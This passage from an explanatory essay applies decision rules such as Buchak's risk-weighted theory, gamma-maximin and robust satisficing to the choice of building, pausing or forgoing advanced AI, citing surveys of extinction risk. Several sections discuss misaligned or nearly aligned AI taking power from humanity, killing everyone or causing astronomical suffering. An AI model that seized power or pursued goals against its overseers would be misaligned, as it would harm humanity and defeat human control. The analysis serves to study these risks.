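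| Project | Gain with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|
| Cut the chance of extinction from 10 to 8 per cent | 1.82 |
| Improve the decent future from 50 to 51.25 | 1.00 |
| Raise the chance of the superb future from 10 to 12 per cent | 0.22 |

Caution of this kind therefore favours safety research over projects that make a superb future more likely. But a donor might be risk-averse in a different way. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes three attitudes. Some people want to avoid the worst states of the world, some want to avoid making no difference or doing harm, and some distrust uncertain probabilities. Rethink Priorities modelled all three for donations to existential-risk projects, animal welfare and global health.

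It considered a risky type of existential-risk project, with a higher expected value but a greater chance of backfiring, and a conservative type that was more likely to help. The effects of each lasted either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years. The table gives results for moderate risk aversion, as orders of magnitude of value per $1,000 donated. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of value, and a negative score means that donating is worse than not donating. Only scores in the same column are comparable.

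| Donation | Ordinary average | Avoiding the worst (Buchak's rule) | Avoiding the worst, with strong distrust of uncertain probabilities | Avoiding gifts that fail or do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project, longer effects | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 |
| Conservative project, longer effects | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Risky project, shorter effects | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Conservative project, shorter effects | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
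| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The long-lasting existential-risk projects still rank highest under Buchak's rule alone, but even a slight dislike of gifts that fail or do harm puts them below malaria nets. For example, a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people saves as many on average as saving 10 for certain. A donor who would need a 3 per cent chance before taking that gamble should not, in this model, fund any of the existential-risk projects.

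Rethink Priorities describes many of its inputs as guesses and its model of existential risk as simplified. The exact scores therefore deserve little trust, but the contrast between the three attitudes is useful because people often call all of them caution. The organisation has since said it plans to use several decision theories alongside expected value to find options that do well under all of them.

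Risk aversion about the difference one makes favours whichever option people regard as the default, as the worked table shows. Measured against Forgo, Build gains 50 in Safe and 90 in Decline and loses 50 in Unsafe. With r(p) = p² and the same 20 per cent chance of Decline, building is then worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is below about 30 per cent. But if continued development is the baseline and Forgo is measured against Build, giving up AI is not worthwhile even at an 80 per cent chance of extinction. Applying Buchak's rule to the outcomes themselves gives a threshold of 40 per cent whichever option is the baseline.

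### The Allais case

The best-known objection to Buchak's theory is that, like maximin, it violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. In one form, the axiom implies that if two gambles give the same result in some state, that state should not affect the choice between them. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais devised a test of this in which the prizes depend on a ticket drawn from 100.

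| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A and C to D. A and B give the same prize as each other for tickets 1 to 89, and C and D also match each other on those tickets. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical, so no set of utilities can make both preferences consistent with maximising expected utility. Buchak's rule can produce both preferences. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and r(p) = p², the rule values B at 1 and A at 0.99, and C at 0.020 and D at 0.012.

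*Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's 2013 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lists three possible responses: give up expected utility, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the preferences fit the standard theory. Redescribing them might mean counting the pain of having turned down a certain million as part of A's worst outcome. Buchak defends giving up expected utility. In another review, *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed remarks that a mismatch between the axioms and what people do may not matter to a theory of what they ought to do.

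There is little evidence on why people choose this way. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, cites a 1968 study in which about 40 per cent of participants made the Allais choices. When asked which of two prepared arguments was more logical, 80 per cent picked the argument for those choices in one experiment and 50 per cent in another. In a 2003 study that used health outcomes instead of money, 14 of 38 people showed the pattern, and seven explained both choices. Two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons suggesting a shifting sense of what counts as a loss, and three mixed the two. The philosopher James Joyce thinks the shifting sense of loss, which is irrational, could explain the whole pattern. Seven people are too few to settle whether he is right, and Buchak accepts that different people may have different reasons.

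The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raise a more practical difficulty. A prize of a million dollars can lead to many final outcomes, since it might buy a happy life or a house with lead in the soil. Under expected utility, one can replace such a prize with its average value. Buchak's rule doesn't allow this, because it applies only to final outcomes. When Thoma and Weisberg treated each prize as a spread of outcomes, the rule could reproduce the Allais choices only under implausible assumptions. Buchak answers that a more realistic spread solves the problem, since a million dollars mainly makes the worst lives less likely. She adds that thought experiments ask people to treat the prizes as final.

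That second answer does not help with AI policy, where each cell of the table covers a huge range of futures. Suppose success with AI is equally likely to score 50 or 150 instead of a certain 100. The averages stay the same, but with r(p) = p² the highest tolerable chance of extinction falls from 40 to 31 per cent. If a decent world without AI is also equally likely to score 25 or 75, the threshold rises back to 39 per cent. Under expected utility it is 58 per cent in all three cases. These scores are all illustrative. Applying Buchak's rule to a small table therefore assumes a lot about how widely outcomes vary within each cell.

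### Changing one's mind halfway

Violating independence can also lead people to make plans they will not carry out. Suppose, again using illustrative figures, that a government tests a new AI system. There is an 80 per cent chance that the tests will prove it safe, in which case building it yields 100. Otherwise the result will be inconclusive, leaving a 60 per cent chance that the system is safe. Giving up AI at that point would yield 50 for certain.

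With r(p) = p², the plan to build regardless of the test result is worth 84.6 before the tests, because its overall chance of success is 92 per cent. The plan to stop after an inconclusive result is worth 82, so the government plans to build regardless. But if the result is inconclusive, building is then worth 36 and stopping is worth 50, so the government stops. A government that maximised expected utility would also plan to build regardless (92 against 90), but it would still build after an inconclusive result (60 against 50).

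A risk-averse government that foresaw its change of mind would give up as much as 2.6 points to make stopping impossible, which is an awkward recommendation for a cautious rule.

Buchak argues that people should evaluate whole courses of action rather than each choice in isolation. On that view, the government should carry out its original plan. A determined person might manage this, but the ministers who receive an inconclusive result may not be those who made the plan, and they would have to build a system they would rather abandon, given their own attitude to risk. Critics also argue that people with such preferences will accept sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Buchak rejects this in her book, and Joyce disputes her defence.

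### People who might never exist

Buchak's case for caution on behalf of future people depends on respecting their attitudes to risk, which we do not know. Mogensen (2024) argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that this respect has no clear meaning when the choice determines who will exist.

His argument starts with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have the Allais preferences. One option gives Afryea gamble A and Beom-seok gamble D on the same draw. The other gives Afryea gamble B and Beom-seok gamble C. Both people prefer the second option, but their combined welfare is the same under both options, whichever ticket comes up. If we add their welfare first and apply the risk function to the totals, the options are equally good. To respect what the two people want, we must calculate the risk-weighted value of each person's gamble and then add those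 values.

This cannot be done for somebody who would exist in only some of the outcomes. Mogensen holds that such a person has no level of welfare in the other outcomes, so the gamble has no risk-weighted value for them. Some philosophers assign zero welfare to non-existence, but he finds this as hard to believe as the claim that logic has a temperature. Counting only people who are certain to exist avoids this problem, but makes the principle nearly irrelevant to the distant future.

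He also considers applying the risk function twice, first to calculate each person's prospects assuming a particular population exists, and then across the possible populations. In his example, adding a person with a life worth living to one outcome, without affecting anyone else, lowers the value of the gamble from 6.67 to 4.56. The method is inconsistent with Buchak's theory because it applies the risk function to averages instead of final outcomes.

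Mogensen's targets include Richard Pettigrew's argument that risk aversion could favour human extinction. Pettigrew replies that only the choice of risk function has to be justifiable to the people affected, and that we could then combine their attitudes into one function and apply it to total welfare. Mogensen answers that this would still permit the option that both Afryea and Beom-seok reject. It would be hard to tell them that we had respected their attitudes when any risk function would have permitted the same choice.

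The objection is weaker for AI than for climate change, because a fatal AI system would kill people who already exist, and Buchak's principle can apply to all eight billion of them. The conflict between the two ways of adding up also disappears if everyone faces the same gamble, since it arises only when different people do well in different states. And we could survey these people about their attitudes to risk, whereas we have to guess at those of future generations.

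## What if the probabilities are known only as ranges?

Buchak's rule needs a probability for every outcome, while maximin and minimax regret use none. Most people's knowledge falls in between. They doubt that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 per cent or 99 per cent, but they cannot say why it should be 12 per cent instead of 20. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty. Several decision rules can work with a range of probabilities, though someone still has to supply that range.

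### How far apart the estimates are

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024 it invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues the year before, and it analysed 1,580 responses. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median in the 2023 survey was 5 per cent. Across three versions of the question in the 2024 survey, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

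The table compares these answers with others. The individual estimates come from the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and the Harvard figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The superforecasters are from the 2022 tournament.

| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
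|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | 10% (median) |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | Extinction from AI within a decade | Over 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 50.5% (mean) |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction, no time limit given | About 50% |
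| Marcus Williams of OpenAI, September 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

These people did not all answer the same question, and none of the questions matches the Unsafe state exactly. The researchers' figure includes disempowerment as well as extinction, which raises it, but it also allows for futures in which nobody builds advanced AI or developers learn to build it safely, which lowers it. Williams's condition is the closest to Build.

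The wording of a survey question can greatly affect the answers. In the 2024 survey, the median date by which machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but for automating every occupation it was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of such framing effects and adds that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. The extinction figures seem steadier. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of the question in 2023 had median answers of 5 or 10 per cent.

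Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers about their concerns and found that most of these were about things other than extinction. This may conflict less than it seems with the survey that asked for probabilities, since someone can put extinction at 10 per cent and still worry more about harms that have already begun.

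*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the researchers' question to 241 models from 33 developers. This adds little, because the models learned from human writing, probably including reports of earlier surveys. The view of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, sounds more like a range than a single number. He called a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

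### Comparing the lowest averages

**Gamma-maximin** selects the option whose lowest expected utility across the range of probabilities is highest. It is equivalent to maximising expected utility when the range is a single probability, and to maximin when the range runs from 0 to 100 per cent.

In the worked table, whose numbers are illustrative, Build does worst when the chance of Unsafe is at the top of its range, and Forgo does worst when the chance of Decline is. If Decline is at most 20 per cent likely, Forgo is worth at least 42, so building loses once the upper bound on Unsafe exceeds 58 per cent, the same threshold as under expected utility. (The 42 is a guaranteed average. The world could still decline and score 10.)

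Only the upper bounds affect the choice. A government that thinks the chance of extinction could be anything from 1 to 60 per cent chooses Forgo, while one that is sure the chance is 57 per cent chooses Build. Unlike maximin, though, the rule can respond to safety evidence that falls short of proof. Evidence that lowered the upper bound from 70 to 50 per cent would change the choice from Forgo to Build.

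Only Williams's estimate in the table exceeds 58 per cent. A government that accepted no estimate higher than Irving's 50 per cent would build, and so would one that trusted only the superforecasters, although Irving's figure is about 130 times theirs.

But suppose a decent world without AI scores 90 instead of 50, because the chooser either expects only modest gains from AI or cares little about them, which is a mild version of Rawls's condition. Forgo then guarantees 74, and the bound falls to 26 per cent.

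| Highest chance of Decline | Bound on Unsafe if a decent world without AI scores 50 | Bound if it scores 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 58% | 26% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% |

If the probability of Decline is at most 20 per cent, each ten-point change in that score moves the bound by eight percentage points. The value of AI's gains therefore matters as much as the range, though people argue far more about the chance of extinction.

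On the same illustrative scores, a pause whose tests catch half of all unsafe systems can also win, provided the upper bound on Unsafe lies between the same limits as before, 37 and 68 per cent. If the quality of the tests is also uncertain, the lowest plausible catch rate is the one that counts. With an upper bound of 50 per cent, Pause beats Build only if the tests are sure to catch at least 31 per cent of unsafe systems. If they might catch none, Pause always loses to Build.

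### Mixing the best and worst cases

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for people who find maximin too pessimistic. They score each option by multiplying the value of its worst outcome by a weight α between 0 and 1, multiplying the value of its best outcome by 1 − α, and adding the results. The rule is the same as maximin when α is 1 and considers only the best outcome when α is 0.

In the original table, Build is worth 100(1 − α) and Forgo is worth 10α + 50(1 − α). Forgo is better only if α, the weight on the worst case, is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. If a decent world without AI scores 90 instead of 50, α only has to be above 1/2.

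The same mixture works with ranges, using each option's lowest and highest expected utility. Suppose the chance of Unsafe is between 1 and 70 per cent and the chance of Decline is between 0 and 20 per cent. Build then has an expected utility between 30 and 99 and Forgo between 42 and 50, so Forgo ranks higher if α is above 80 per cent.

Evidence about AI can't determine α, because α expresses the chooser's temperament. Hurwicz's rule also ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. Build scores 100 in both Safe and Decline. If it scored 0 in Safe instead, its best and worst outcomes would be unchanged, so the rule would give it the same value.

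### Doing well enough on most estimates

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object that gamma-maximin and Hurwicz's rule both give extreme probabilities too much influence. They compare the range to a committee in which each member holds one of the probabilities that the evidence allows. Under gamma-maximin, only the most pessimistic member's assessment of each option counts. Under Hurwicz's rule, the most optimistic member's assessment counts too.

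**Robust satisficing** considers the full range of probabilities. It comes from a method developed at the RAND Corporation, in which analysts use computer models to see how policies perform in many possible futures. In a 2000 study, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a technology subsidy and a combination of the two under 1,611 sets of assumptions. They looked for a policy that would do reasonably well under most of them, because the best policy under one set might be disastrous if those assumptions were wrong.

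In the version that Mogensen and Thorstad favour, the chooser sets an acceptable level of expected utility and picks the option that reaches it on the largest share of the probabilities in the range. RAND's analysts usually count an option as acceptable if it has little regret, but whether it passes can then depend on which other options are available. A fixed level avoids this menu dependence. It also fits the ordinary meaning of catastrophe, since a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

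They compare the rule to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. The alternative, picking the option that is best under the largest share of the probabilities, is like an election where each person has one vote. If 60 per cent of the committee prefers a combined climate policy and 40 per cent a simple tax, the combined policy wins. But if somebody proposes two versions of the combined policy and its supporters divide equally, the tax wins with 40 per cent against 30 for each version. Anyone could split the support for Pause in the same way by proposing a one-year and a two-year version.

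The next table applies the rule to the ranges used for Hurwicz's rule, weighting every combination of probabilities equally. It shows the share of combinations in which each option reaches the acceptable level. Under Pause, tests catch half of all unsafe systems. All the scores are illustrative.

| Acceptable level | Build | Pause | Forgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 45 | 78% | 93% | 63% |
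| 60 | 57% | 61% | 0% |
| 70 | 42% | 39% | 0% |

Pause ranks first or ties for first until the level reaches about 66, when Build overtakes it. A chooser who sets a high level therefore takes more risk, because only success with AI can reach it. At a level of 25, all three options always pass, so the chooser needs another way to decide among them.

An option can also have an acceptable average and still be very dangerous. At a level of 40, Build passes even with a 60 per cent chance of extinction. If an option is instead acceptable only when the chance of extinction from AI is at most 1 per cent, Forgo always passes and the other two almost never do.

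So the standard for tolerable risk needs as much scrutiny as the range of probabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of surveyed national security professionals put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. People can evidently compare a risk with a standard without agreeing on a precise probability, although the sample was small (Mauro, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

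A more basic worry is that counting every combination equally amounts to treating them as equally probable. Savage argued that anyone who assigns probabilities to probabilities has thereby settled on a single figure. Here the averages are 35.5 per cent for Unsafe and 10 per cent for Decline. A chooser could simply use those to maximise expected utility, and Pause would score slightly higher than Build, at 65.0 to 64.5.

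Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the reply that if the evidence supports only a vague opinion, no single probability in the range is correct, so the share of the range on which an option passes does not measure the chance of anything. They are not sure how persuasive this is, because RAND's analysts often write as if there were a correct probability that nobody knows. They also note that there is almost no evidence on how well any such method works over the long run.

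### Who sets the range

Under gamma-maximin, one expert's estimate can decide the outcome, whatever thousands of other researchers think. With the worked table's illustrative numbers and a probability of Decline of at most 20 per cent, a government that accepts Irving's 50 per cent as its highest estimate builds, because Build's lowest expected value is 50 and Forgo's is 42. If the government also accepts Williams's 70 per cent, Build's lowest expected value falls to 30 and the government gives up AI.

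Supporters of building can use the same tactic with Decline. MacAskill's estimates implied, on a rough calculation, a 52 per cent chance of stagnation this century in a world without advanced AI. If the range for Decline extends that far, Forgo guarantees only 29, and Build wins again with 30. The result then depends on two extreme estimates, and perhaps nobody believes both.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, gives a reason not to exclude anyone too quickly. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the space shuttle *Challenger*'s seals warned against launching in the cold, but managers overruled them and the shuttle exploded. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price admits that those engineers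 had a closer connection to the danger than AI researchers have to a system nobody has built yet.

This is a good argument for taking the danger seriously, but not for treating 70 per cent as well supported. Price's crude ceiling for an acceptable risk, based on airline accidents, is about one in 10 million. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is far above that, so someone who accepts his ceiling doesn't need Williams's estimate to find the risk unacceptable.

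One compromise is to drop the most extreme answers, but the choice between Build and Forgo can then depend on how many are dropped. If a decent world without AI scores 90, dropping the highest 26 per cent of the researchers' answers leaves an upper bound just under 25 per cent, and Build is narrowly the better choice. Dropping fewer could push the bound above 26 per cent and make Forgo the better choice.

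The choice of people to ask matters too. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Irving gave his estimate in an interview series by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found people through its own contacts and spoke to a disproportionate number of safety researchers. A government that plans to use gamma-maximin should choose its panel and decide how many answers to drop before any member gives an estimate.

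## Does aversion to futures worse than extinction favour building or not building?

The worst result of building AI considered so far is extinction, which scores 0 in the worked table. Some futures could be worse, because people or other beings would survive in such misery that it would have been better if nobody had. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, writes that longtermists, who give priority to the very long-run future, seem to worry more than they used to about dangers from AI other than extinction. She mentions several possible causes, including better prospects for aligning AI and concerns about how the United States is governed, but is unsure how much to read into the change.

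Terrible futures could follow from giving up AI as well as from building it, so adding them to the list does not necessarily strengthen the cautious case against building. If the worst futures on the list came from forgoing AI, caution could be a reason to build.

### Candidates on each side

Building advanced AI could lead to a future worse than extinction in at least four ways:

- A dictator or small group could use AI to keep power indefinitely. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, argues that an AI in power would be hard to overthrow from within, because it could reprogram its servants to want to obey, as no human king could. A dictator who controlled such a system might have the same advantage.
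- If digital minds (minds that run on computers) can suffer, their owners could create them in enormous numbers as workers, experimental subjects or entertainment.
- Powerful AI systems could go to war. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, imagines AIs from different civilisations meeting in space and fighting over resources because they cannot agree on a compromise.
- Developers could give an AI almost the right goals. Tomasik's example is an AI that sets out to create huge numbers of happy simulated people but skimps on the detail, so that they develop mental disorders.

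There are at least two ways for Forgo:

- Enforcing a ban could require a world government with thorough surveillance, which could turn into a tyranny.
- Suffering that AI might have ended could continue, such as disease, factory farming and hunger among wild animals.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a cause or cure for risks of astronomical suffering*, argue that superintelligence could cause or prevent severe suffering on an astronomical scale. They consider such risks comparable to extinction in severity and probability.

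A future has to be extraordinarily bad to score below 0, though. Most people who lived under twentieth-century dictatorships still wanted to live, so a harsh world government would normally score above extinction. So would continuing disease and poverty, since the present world contains plenty of both. Someone who counts animal welfare might disagree, because farmed and wild animals may experience more suffering than happiness. But on that view the present world may already be worse than an empty one, regardless of what anyone decides about AI.

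### Pettigrew's argument

Reducing the risk of extinction makes every kind of long future more likely, including the miserable ones. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) examines what follows if longtermists adopt Buchak's risk-weighted rule. He considers four futures and measures their value in years of life at the highest level of happiness.

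| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Ten billion people at a time live in unremitting pain for a billion years | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can support a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, or one that works for a peaceful end to humanity and raises the chance by the same amount. Either way, the probabilities of the other three futures change in proportion. On average, the first charity adds about a billion units, because the wonderful future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. Using the same money to save 100 young children from a fatal illness would add only about 7,000 years of life.

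The order reverses with the risk function r(p) = p^1.5, which is less cautious than the p² used for the worked table. A birdwatcher with this attitude would value a coin toss between seeing 100 new species and seeing none about as much as seeing 35 for certain. But the function has a large effect on tiny probabilities. The wonderful future's one chance in 100,000 counts as only about one in 32 million, while the miserable future's one chance in 10 million counts as about one in 6.7 million. Because the miserable future gets nearly five times as much weight, making both more likely in proportion does more harm than good, and this donor's best choice is the charity that hastens extinction.

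Pettigrew also argues that this could be the right choice even for people who aren't averse to risk themselves. He describes eight climbers roped together on a mountain. The leader must decide whether to cross a dangerous section without consulting the others, but she knows that five of the group would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, which suggests giving extra weight to more cautious people when a decision could seriously harm them. Many people in any future population are likely to be cautious.

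He finds that the result holds for any initial probability of extinction. Adding artificial minds does not change it either, because the miserable future would also contain more of them. Counting art and science as valuable in themselves can restore the usual order, but with a risk weighting of p^1.5 they would have to multiply the value of the wonderful future by about 2.5.

The result is more sensitive to the chance of the miserable future. If that chance were one in 30 million and the chance of the wonderful future stayed the same, the rule would favour preventing extinction with p^1.5. With p², the recommendation changes at about one in 100 million. Nobody can estimate the chance of a billion years of misery to within a factor of ten, so the argument is better evidence of what the rule could recommend than of what it does.

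Pettigrew presents the argument as a challenge. He expects many readers to reject either the longtermists' way of valuing futures or their view that only consequences matter, and he does not know which conclusion to draw. He hopes nobody will redirect their donations because of it.

### Three replies

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, first deny that we need to adopt other people's attitudes to risk. If someone's attitude to risk is just their judgement about how to pursue their goals, we have little reason to follow it in decisions that affect their interests, unless we represent them. If it reflects their interests, following it leads to the kind of conflict in Mogensen's example of Afryea and Beom-seok, where everyone prefers one of two options that an impartial observer would consider equally good.

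They think a duty not to impose serious risks without consent explains the climbing case better, though they don't claim that this duty exists. It would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without knowing the patient's attitude to risk. Applied to AI, the duty supports Häggström's objection to launching superintelligence without the public's agreement, but not hastening extinction. However, the reply doesn't refute Pettigrew's argument as it applies to donors who are risk-averse themselves.

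The second reply is that our choices affect who will exist and what their attitudes to risk will be. Suppose a woman can have a child now, who will be either very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious, or a different child later, who will certainly be satisfied but will grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude implies that she should have made the other choice, because having the cautious child is the gamble and having the risk-loving child is the safe option.

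This problem would be worse for digital minds, because their makers might be able to choose the minds' attitudes to risk. A company could then justify a reckless plan by creating minds that enjoy taking risks.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's third reply, the most important one for AI policy, is that even a very risk-averse donor should not work to hasten extinction if there is a better way to avoid a miserable future. Efforts to prevent permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming could reduce the same danger while making good futures more likely, and they would help people alive now. Trying to end humanity could also make misery more likely. Few people would go along with it voluntarily, and the remaining methods, such as burning fossil fuels, building weapons and rushing towards advanced AI, could all leave survivors in a worse world. AI, for example, might take power from humanity without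 killing everyone.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that Buchak's rule has strange implications about waiting. In one example, there is a 30 per cent chance that the civilisations on Earth and a nearby planet will both become dystopias (worth −100 each) and a 70 per cent chance that both will become utopias (worth 100 each). With the risk function p², the gamble isn't worth taking on either planet. Humanity can end life on Earth immediately, or wait for an even chance of developing the technology to prevent civilisation on both planets. Ending life immediately scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. Waiting scores lower because the new ability adds a middling outcome, which takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

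### Extinction by AI would not leave an empty universe

In Pettigrew's example, humanity ends peacefully and nobody is left to suffer, but an AI that killed everyone would probably remain active afterwards. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) notes that the amount of suffering could differ tremendously between outcomes in which humans go extinct, since a misaligned AI might colonise space. So someone who accepted Pettigrew's argument could not treat dangerous AI as a substitute for his peaceful ending.

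Tomasik, who prioritises preventing suffering, compares an uncontrolled AI with one whose goals come from human values. He says the uncontrolled AI might need vast numbers of robot workers and virtual scientists, and might run detailed simulations of brains and ecosystems to learn about them. The scores below are his guesses, which he describes as made up, in arbitrary units of suffering.

| Source of suffering | Uncontrolled AI | AI with human-inspired goals |
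|---|---|---|
| Minds that do the AI's work | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | – |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | – | −15 |
| Wild animals and simulations of nature | – | −3.2 |
| Unforeseen ways to make the universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
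| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

The totals are too close, and the guesses too rough, to show which kind of AI would cause more suffering. Human empathy improves some of the scores, but humans are also more likely to want simulations full of conscious beings, and some of those simulations might contain terrible suffering. The table leaves out happiness. Anyone who also values happiness would add a great deal to the right-hand column and probably much less to the left.

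An uncontrolled AI might cause little suffering. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider's suggestion that a superintelligence might do without consciousness, much as an experienced driver handles a familiar road without thinking. Gloor leans towards the opposite view because evolution has produced many minds that can feel, which he takes as weak evidence that some of the easiest ways to build a mind include the ability to suffer.

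Gloor adds that the amount of suffering might depend on how easily the AI could achieve its goals. An AI whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would devote most of its resources to paperclips, which cannot suffer. An AI whose only goal was to protect a single paperclip would have almost all its resources left for defence, research and simulations, which might involve minds that suffer.

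These writers do not agree on whether to build AI. Tomasik would like governments to fund less AI research, and Gloor warns that work on preventing suffering must not speed up AI development. But Sotala and Gloor argue that superintelligence could also be a cure for suffering, which is a reason not to give it up for good. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that people cause by accident, suffering they cause on purpose and suffering from natural processes. The case for AI as a cure seems strongest for natural suffering, because nobody has to be persuaded or defeated before it can end. The case is much weaker for deliberate cruelty, because AI would also give cruel people more power.

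### AI that is almost aligned

Safety research could raise the risk of a future worse than extinction. An AI with random goals would be unlikely to fill the universe with suffering people, because it would have no particular interest in people, but one with nearly human goals might do so by mistake. Tomasik therefore suspects that the risk of such a disaster is highest when safety research has advanced far enough to give AI roughly human goals but not far enough to keep humans in control.

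This side effect would have to be very large to outweigh the benefits of pausing to improve safety. Suppose, using illustrative figures on the worked table's scale, that safety research reduces the chance of extinction from 30 to 10 per cent but creates a 2 per cent chance of a near miss that scores −80. The chance of success rises from 70 to 88 per cent. With r(p) = p², the value of building rises from 49 to about 74. The research would lower the value of building only if a near miss scored below about −720, or below −900 under expected utility.

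Someone who cares mainly about suffering might well give a near miss a score that low. In response, Gloor suggests reordering safety research so that developers first solve the problems that could lead to the worst near misses. He also suggests giving an AI a simpler backup goal that would take over if its main goal failed certain safety checks. Most people could support such measures whatever they thought about suffering, though developers would have to work out how to trigger the backup reliably.

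### When risk aversion favours building

Caution can favour building AI if the worst future comes from giving it up. In the worked table, suppose that Forgo scores −80 in Decline instead of 10, because the world without AI could become a lasting and brutal tyranny. Suppose also that the chances are 20 per cent for Decline, 78 per cent for Unsafe and 2 per cent for Safe. Building then has a 22 per cent chance of success. These numbers are illustrative.

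Forgo has an expected utility of 24 and Build has one of 22, so Forgo ranks higher. Under risk-weighted choice with r(p) = p², Forgo is worth 3.2 and Build about 4.8, so Build ranks higher. The weighting treats Forgo's 20 per cent chance of tyranny as 36 per cent, which lowers Forgo's value more than the extra weight on extinction lowers Build's.

Suppose AI could also lead to a future that scores −80. If 2 of the 78 percentage points for Unsafe move from extinction to that future, Build's value falls to about 1.7 and Forgo is again the better option. The table adds a more cautious risk function, close to the most cautious that Buchak considers reasonable. The last column gives the chance of a −80 future from AI at which Build stops being the better option, if that chance is taken out of the chance of extinction.

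| Risk function | Forgo | Build, if extinction is its worst outcome | Build, with a 2% chance of −80 | Chance of −80 at which Build loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p | 24 | 22 | 20.4 | Loses already |
| r(p) = p² | 3.2 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 1% |
| r(p) = p^2.5 | −5.6 | 2.3 | −1.7 | 4% |

With p^2.5, a 2 per cent chance of the terrible future is too low to make Forgo the better choice. As the chooser becomes more cautious, the figure in the last column approaches 20 per cent, which is the chance that Forgo leads to an equally bad outcome.

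The example depends on unusual numbers. If extinction is Build's worst outcome, p² and expected utility disagree only when the chance of extinction is between 76 and 82 per cent, which is higher than any estimate in the earlier table of forecasts, including Williams's 70 per cent. Below that range, both favour Build. The tyranny also has to be very bad. With a 20 per cent chance of Decline, p² permits Build at a higher risk of extinction than expected utility does only if Decline scores below about −70. At −50, expected utility permits Build up to a 70 per cent chance of extinction and p² only up to 63 per cent, so risk aversion still favours Forgo.

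If Decline scored −90, Forgo's risk-weighted value would be slightly below 0. Certain extinction would then rank above giving up AI, even though a world without AI would have an 80 per cent chance of being decent. This is the kind of conclusion Pettigrew reached, but with much larger probabilities.

### Which side has the worse worst case?

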